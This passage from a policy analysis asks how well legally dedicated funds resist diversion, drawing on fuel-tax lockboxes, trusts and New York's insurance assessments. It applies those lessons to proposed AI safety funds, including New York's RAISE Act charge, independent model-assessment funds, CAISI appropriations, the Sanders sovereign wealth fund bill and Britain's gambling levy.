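The widest evidence on constitutional protection concerns fuel taxes, because so many states reserve them for transport. The National Conference of State Legislatures reviewed all 50 states and mapped those that dedicate their fuel taxes by constitution or statute. Drawing on that review, the University of Vermont (2024) concluded that legislators can often divert the money anyway. *Gas Tax Amendments Headed to Voters in Maryland, Wisconsin* (Dawid, 2014) reports that state highway officials reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 survey, which found that the protections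 on transport funds were "not tamper-proof".

Reason Foundation's *How much gas tax money states divert away from roads* found that 20 states spend some fuel tax on public transport, walking and cycling, and ten spend some on police and safety services. New York and New Jersey give more than a third to public transport. The foundation counts all of this as diversion because it believes drivers should get roads for their fuel tax, but that definition is too broad. Buying a bus with fuel tax is diversion if the law reserved the tax for roads, but not if the law reserved it for "transportation". The police spending is more suspicious, but whether it is diversion also depends on what the law allowed.

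These surveys show that leaks are common, but not whether constitutional funds leak less than statutory ones. To find out, a researcher could list every dedicated fund in the 50 states just before the recessions of 2001 and 2007, record each one's legal form and balance, and count the sweeps over the next three years. Comparing funds within the same state would help, since they face the same deficit and politicians.

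### How far the cases can be trusted

The 13 cases in the table are famous because people fought over them, so the failures among them don't show that most earmarks fail. Thousands of other dedicated funds never reach a court or a national newspaper, either because nobody diverts the money or because nobody objects. The GAO reported in 1995 that states earmarked about 24 percent of their tax collections, ranging from 4 percent in Kentucky to 87 percent in Alabama.

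Strong protections may also look better than they are because popular programmes get them. Voters have approved transport lockboxes with an average of 68 percent of the vote since 2010, according to Eno. Ballotpedia's *Restricted use funds ballot measures* lists eight statewide measures from 2012 to 2016, of which voters approved seven. Some of the eight changed existing restrictions instead of creating new ones. Still, fear of the same voters might have kept legislatures from diverting many of these funds even under an ordinary statute.

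The bias can also run the other way. Maryland, Wisconsin and California all voted on lockboxes after their governments had taken transport money. If states with a history of raids are the most likely to adopt amendments, a simple comparison will make the amendments look useless. Ballotpedia's *Illinois Transportation Taxes and Fees Lockbox Amendment (2016)* records that voters approved another such lockbox, but approval doesn't show how well it works.

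Some of these doubts don't apply to Oklahoma, because its legislature acted in 2020 and 2025 and the rule stopped it. But one trust's survival is weak evidence about the future. A fund with a 5 percent chance of losing its money each year would still have a 28 percent chance of lasting 25 years. Luck also played some part in 2026, when the plan to move $1 billion out of the trust never reached a statewide vote. On the session's last day, the Senate leader who had backed the plan tried to replace its text with a measure on Medicaid. KGOU reports that the Medicaid plan had already met opposition from Democrats and from conservative Republicans in the Freedom Caucus. The trust's defenders may still have to win a statewide vote later.

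The evidence for trusts is even thinner. Wisconsin's doctors won by five votes to two, on wording that the legislature had strengthened only four years before it took the money. The evidence against ordinary statutes is much stronger, because it rests on a clear legal principle as well as the cases. A legislature may choose to keep a promise it can repeal, but the people relying on that promise usually cannot force the legislature to keep it.

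## Applying the lessons to proposed AI safety funds

Several American proposals would make AI companies pay into a dedicated fund, but the largest would spend the money on household incomes, jobs or training. Few would fund AI safety, meaning research, testing and oversight to prevent serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. By December 2026 New York had passed a law charging developers for oversight, and two published plans would collect money from them for independent testing.

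### Who would pay, and for what

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most direct proposal for a safety fund. The leading companies would pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay outside experts to test the companies' models. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big listed companies pay their financial auditors.

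The plan is meant to make assessors independent of the companies they test, because many are small organisations that rely on those companies for contracts. Koivula and Tlaie compare them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a similar fund run through a federal regulator. Developers would pay examination fees into the fund, and the regulator would pass the money to accredited private examiners. The plan covers only companies that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would do all the examinations at first. Private examiners would join only after the regulator certified that there were enough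 good ones, and ARI is not sure there ever will be.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, mentions a common industry fund and government money as two ways to pay evaluators. It does not suggest a rate, or a fee to support the agency that would supervise developers.

Other plans rely on Congress to pay for testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, a permanent institution with its own appropriation. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $100 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* gives the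 equivalent figure of $300 million over three years. An authorisation only allows Congress to provide the money later, so Congress would still have to appropriate it. ARI's fees would not solve this problem, because they would go to private examiners. ARI wants "dedicated funding" for the government's own examiners but does not say where it would come from.

The taxes proposed for purposes other than AI safety are much bigger. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) would transfer half the shares of large AI companies to a public fund for household payments and public services. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee have proposed an excise tax whose revenue would fund jobs.

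*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, proposes a National Workforce Transition Fund to pay for training and help employers keep workers. The fund would receive the revenue from suspending bonus depreciation on AI data centre equipment for five years. This tax break lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. Without the break, the company deducts the same cost over several years, so the Treasury collects more tax at first and less later. The fund would get the early gain and the general budget would bear the later loss, which makes this earmark partly a form of borrowing.

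Warner's package would also require the National Security Agency to lead tests of new models before their release. His summary names a source of money for the workers but none for the tests.

### New York's charge on developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version after complaining that the original was not specific enough. The act sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers.

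The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act. A developer that doesn't pay may not develop or operate such a model in New York. The office will collect reports of safety incidents and, from 2028, publish an annual report. It does not award research grants, so the charge pays only for oversight.

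This is a sensible way to fund a regulator. Developers pay what the office costs, so the office should not build up a large balance for the legislature to sweep. Because the office is new, it also has no existing state budget for the legislature to cut. However, the act does not create a separate account for the money or specify how to calculate each developer's share. The same department also has a long record of charging insurers for other agencies' programmes.

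The department's predecessor, the Insurance Department, recovered its operating costs from insurers. According to New York Insurance Association figures reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2010), about $14 million of its roughly $100 million budget in 2000–01 went to programmes elsewhere in government. By 2009–10 the state was assessing insurers nearly $455 million, and the amount passed to other programmes had grown more than 22 times, which implies more than $300 million, or about two-thirds of the total. The association wanted lower charges, but the state won the resulting lawsuit without relying on a denial that the charges covered other departments' programmes.

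The association sued in January 2010, arguing that the law allowed the assessments to pay only for regulating insurance. It was still asking the state to stop in 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *NYIA* (2015). A trial judge ruled for the state that March. The insurers appealed, and the Appellate Division of the Supreme Court of New York ruled against them in October 2016 in *NY Ins. v. State of New York* (2016). New York Appellate Digest's *Department of Finance Properly Included the Costs of Sub-Allocated Programs* explains that the statutes let the department count some programmes run by other departments as operating expenses. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, apparently refused to hear a further appeal, since its entry in *New York Ins. Ass'n v. State* (2017) reads only "denied".

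AI developers would have a better case than the insurers did. The insurers had to pay the operating expenses of a whole department, but the RAISE Act charges developers only for "administering the obligations imposed by this article". New York would find it hard to justify charging them for a university computing centre under that wording. The phrase "all direct and indirect costs" is riskier, because indirect costs could reasonably include part of the department's rent and legal staff. A governor short of money might also include the attorney general's investigators, since the office may send them incident reports.

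The act creates no private right to sue over violations, so a resident who thought the state was diverting the money would have no claim under it. Developers could challenge their bills, as the insurers did, but they would have little reason to complain if the office did too little.

The legislature could reduce the risk with a separate account, an annual statement of costs and a ban on passing the money to other agencies. A later legislature could repeal all three, but it would have to do so openly instead of adding a line to the department's budget.

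### Four funds, clause by clause

New York's charge and three of the proposals are detailed enough to compare.

| Question | New York charge | AI Assessment Fund | ARI examination fund | Sanders fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the money? | The state | An independent non-profit | The federal regulator | The US Treasury |
| Is a yearly vote needed? | Yes, in the state budget | No | Not specified | Yes |
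| Who could sue over the money? | Developers, over their bills | Not specified | Not specified | The bill gives the public no such right |
| What counts as safety? | Preventing "catastrophic risk", such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Independent assessment of general-purpose AI | Testing for five kinds of risk named in the statute | Not a listed use of the payout |
| Who appoints the board? | No board; the office reports to the department's head | Not specified | No board; the regulator is in charge | The president, from congressional leaders' lists |
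| Must ordinary funding continue? | No | No | No, but government examiners must keep part of the work | No |
| Main route left open | Charging for other agencies' costs | Companies stop paying, or cut their own testing | Capping payments, or cutting the government's examiners | Using the payout to replace existing spending |

#### The AI Assessment Fund

The main strength of Koivula and Tlaie's plan is that the money would never enter the treasury, so a legislature could not sweep it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would provide the first payment, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. The non-profit would also set standards for assessors and rotate the assessors between companies.

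The weakness is that companies would pay voluntarily. A company that disliked the results could leave, or pay less by deciding that a data centre serving both AI and ordinary software did not count as AI spending. A signed contract to pay for five years would be much stronger than a pledge, because the non-profit could enforce it in court.

Companies, like governments, can supplant existing spending. Suppose a developer pays $20 million into the fund and cancels $15 million of contracts with outside testers. Spending on tests rises by only $5 million. The swap might still be worthwhile if the old testers had been afraid of losing the developer as a client, because the same money would now buy more honest results. Additionality measures only the change in the amount spent, so it doesn't capture this improvement.

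#### ARI's examination fund

ARI would write five areas of risk into the statute:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- AI systems that automate AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- systems that act against their developers' intentions or escape control

The regulator could add subjects to this list but not remove any. That would stop an unsympathetic official from dropping a subject, though Congress could still change the list.

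The fees should pass through the fund quickly, so there would be little to sweep. But if the fund were an ordinary Treasury account, Congress could limit how much the regulator paid out each year, and examiners would go unpaid while the balance grew.

ARI's best safeguard is that government staff must always carry out some of the examinations in every area of risk, even after private examiners take over most of them. This is a maintenance-of-effort rule measured in work instead of dollars, so inflation cannot erode it. But ARI does not specify what share the government must do, so Congress could dismiss most of the government's examiners and still comply by having the rest do one examination in fifty.

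The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would give lawmakers a regular chance to reconsider it, but opponents could also end the fees and examinations by doing nothing.

#### The Sanders fund

Senator Sanders' bill would collect its tax in newly issued shares. A company with one million shares would issue another million to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company. The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, including makers of computing hardware and advanced robots. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

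The bill's trust fund would be a budget trust fund, which Congress could change by ordinary law. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate each year 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs. If the fund were worth $1 trillion, Congress could provide anything from nothing to $50 billion a year.

Congress would also decide how to spend the money. The purposes listed in the bill include direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, all of which the government already supports. Congress could put the entire $50 billion into existing health programmes, cut their ordinary funding by the same amount and still comply with it.

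The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Young technology companies often pay small dividends or none, so the fund might not have enough cash for a 5 percent payout even if Congress voted for it.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the speaker of the House (three seats), and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules give the board some protection, but less than Oklahoma's tobacco trust has. The bill does not stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so most of the board could change at about the same time.

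The fund's main effect on safety would come from its votes as a shareholder. The commission would vote half the shares of every large AI company and send representatives to their boards. The bill directs it to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when these goals conflict with profit. If the commission wanted to delay a dangerous model, it could probably do more with half the votes than by funding research.

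However, the same owner would want the shares to keep their value. The tobacco settlement gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, and households waiting for an AI dividend would have a similar interest in the companies' growth. A commission that cut the dividend by delaying a popular model would anger many people.

### A hypothetical levy

In a hypothetical case, Congress charges AI developers 0.1 percent of their revenue to pay for a federal safety agency. Their revenue is $100 billion a year, so the levy raises $100 million a year. Before the levy, the agency had an ordinary budget of $60 million.

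Congress can now reduce the benefit in two ways, by capping the agency's spending from the levy at $70 million a year and by cutting the ordinary budget to $10 million. The table shows the effect of each choice, assuming the ordinary budget would have stayed at $60 million without the levy.

| What Congress does | Ordinary budget ($m) | Spent from the levy ($m) | Total ($m) | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
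| Neither | 60 | 100 | 160 | 100% |
| Caps spending from the levy | 60 | 70 | 130 | 70% |
| Cuts the ordinary budget | 10 | 100 | 110 | 50% |
| Both | 10 | 70 | 80 | 20% |

If Congress does both, the additionality rate is

(80 − 60) / 100 = 20 percent

Developers pay an extra $100 million a year, but the agency has only $20 million more to spend, even though it spends nothing on unrelated purposes. A $50 million cut to its ordinary budget frees that amount for other uses. The other $30 million stays unspent in the fund each year, so after four years Congress can sweep a balance of $120 million.

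If concern about AI would have led Congress to raise the ordinary budget to $75 million without the levy, the additionality in the last row is only 5 percent. If Congress would have cut the budget to $40 million, the additionality is 40 percent.

A maintenance-of-effort rule works badly for a levy on AI developers. If the law suspended the levy whenever Congress cut the agency's budget below $60 million, developers would gain from the cut and could lobby for it. If the law instead raised the levy to cover any cut, developers would have a reason to defend the agency's budget, but Congress could shift the whole cost to them.

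A shortage of money at CAISI could make AI releases less safe. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Congress could weaken the tests without repealing them by giving CAISI too little money to hire enough examiners.

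Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of granting automatic permission. This might also protect its budget, because developers would have a strong reason to ask Congress for more examiners if understaffing delayed the release of profitable models.

### What a federal statute cannot promise

No federal statute can stop a later Congress from ending a levy, rescinding its unspent revenue or cutting the agency's other funding. Only an amendment to the US Constitution could fully bind Congress, and three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it, which seems very unlikely for an AI testing budget.

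A state constitution could protect a state levy much better. New York's voters could amend theirs to reserve the charge on developers for AI oversight. Undoing this would then require another amendment, passed by two successively elected legislatures and approved in a statewide vote. But federal law overrides state constitutions. OpenAI wants Congress to pre-empt state laws that cover the same risks, which could leave New York's AI office with no duties and therefore no costs to recover. ARI would instead let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

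A legal trust with named beneficiaries, like Wisconsin's malpractice fund, is a poor fit for AI safety because AI safety is meant to benefit the general public. Lawmakers could name particular universities or testing organisations, but those recipients would then have a claim to the money even after better ones appeared. Naming the developers who paid into the fund would be worse because, with rights like those of Wisconsin's doctors, they could object to spending on tests that might count against their products.

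A privately held fund seems more practical. Congress could pay money to an independent non-profit whose charter limited it to safety research. Later lawmakers could stop future payments, but they would find it very hard to recover what the non-profit already owned. The non-profit itself has to own the money, because Connecticut's legislature swept energy charges even though private electricity companies had collected them.

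An endowment would give the research a steady income, but at a 4 percent payout, producing $100 million a year takes $2.5 billion of capital. Not counting investment returns, the hypothetical levy would need 25 years to raise that much, and it would pay for no research in the meantime. An endowment therefore makes more sense for a large one-off payment, such as a legal settlement or a gift of shares, than for an annual levy.

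Handing over $2.5 billion at once is also risky, because the government cannot easily correct a bad choice of trustees and nobody knows which safety research will matter in twenty years. Paying in stages would limit how much money a mistake could waste.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has recently tried something close to an industry safety levy. For years, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but their licences let them choose how much to give, with no minimum. Critics thought this gave the industry too much influence over research into its own products. In April 2025 the government replaced it with a compulsory levy under the Gambling Act 2005.

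Gambling companies pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. It assigned half to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent, or about £20 million, to research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, manages the research share, and the companies do not choose the projects.

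This is a good model for AI research money. Developers would have to pay, so none could punish a researcher by withdrawing its contribution, and a body that already funds many kinds of science would choose the grants. The AI Assessment Fund, by contrast, would begin with the kind of voluntary payments that Britain abandoned.

The levy has weaker protection against ministers. The 20 percent research share is government policy, so a later government could reduce it without changing the act. The act also lets the money support any of the objectives of gambling regulation, which include keeping crime out of gambling, so a minister could move money from research to enforcement.

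The treatment share is the most exposed to supplanting, because the National Health Service already ran gambling clinics before the levy began, and levy money could replace what it would have spent on them. The government spent less on dedicated research, so there was less for the levy to replace. It is too early to tell whether total spending on any of the three purposes has risen by the full amount of levy money it receives.

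### Would the payers gain influence?

Critics of industry levies argue that a regulator becomes reluctant to offend the companies that pay for it. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. If all five paid equally and one found a way to leave, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. ARI wants to cap the share of an examiner's revenue that may come from any one developer, but an examiner who did no other work would get 20 percent from each of five equal payers and could not meet a lower cap.

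Pooling still helps, because a developer can't choose its examiner or reward a favourable report. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, each large developer would instead hire its own licensed auditor. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

Industry influence may come more from expertise than from money. OpenAI's blueprint calls for CAISI to develop its tests with developers, using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever writes a test for dangerous capabilities also decides what counts as dangerous. A regulator funded entirely from general taxation would face the same problem, since most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them.

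Khan therefore asks whether private examiners are necessary. Government staff could assess five developers without first building a new profession, and who paid the examiners would no longer be a concern. But the staff's salaries would then depend on an annual appropriation unless Congress added a fee.

Payers can also help by watching how the money is spent. Doctors recovered $200 million for Wisconsin's malpractice fund, and insurers spent seven years challenging New York's assessments. But payers mostly want lower charges. They might sue if a government spent their levy on roads, but they would have little reason to sue if it left the levy unspent or cut its own testing budget.

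### What would "safety" cover?

If a fund's purpose is vague, a government can easily stretch it to cover other spending. The draft House bill gives CAISI several duties besides evaluating advanced models, including support for tools that detect AI-generated images and text. Such tools are worthwhile, but a government could spend most of an "AI safety" budget on them and do very little about dangerous models. Another government might decide that safety includes data-centre security or police use of AI.

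A precise list prevents this but may leave out something important. Anthropic's list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. ARI's adds chemical threats, nuclear threats and harmful manipulation. A fund limited to Anthropic's four could not pay for a study of how AI systems manipulate voters, but a fund that used ARI's list could. If informed people already disagree this much, a list that Congress writes today will probably look incomplete within a few years.

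The definition of who must pay can also go out of date. New York's charge applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, a company could develop a dangerous one without paying the charge. ARI would have the regulator review its threshold regularly, and Sanders' bill would require an annual adjustment. New York's act has no such rule, although its AI office can recommend changes each year.

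ARI's approach to the list is a reasonable compromise, because the regulator can add a new risk quickly but needs Congress to drop an old one. It works less well for a fund with a fixed income, where every addition leaves less for the subjects already on the list. A minimum share for each subject would prevent some from getting too little, but would also keep money in areas that no longer needed it.

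There is a good case for letting lawmakers move the money to other uses. If someone used AI to start an epidemic, vaccines and protective equipment would be more urgent than more model tests, but a fund restricted to testing could not pay for them. An emergency clause could allow a loan with a fixed repayment date, as California's Proposition 1A did.
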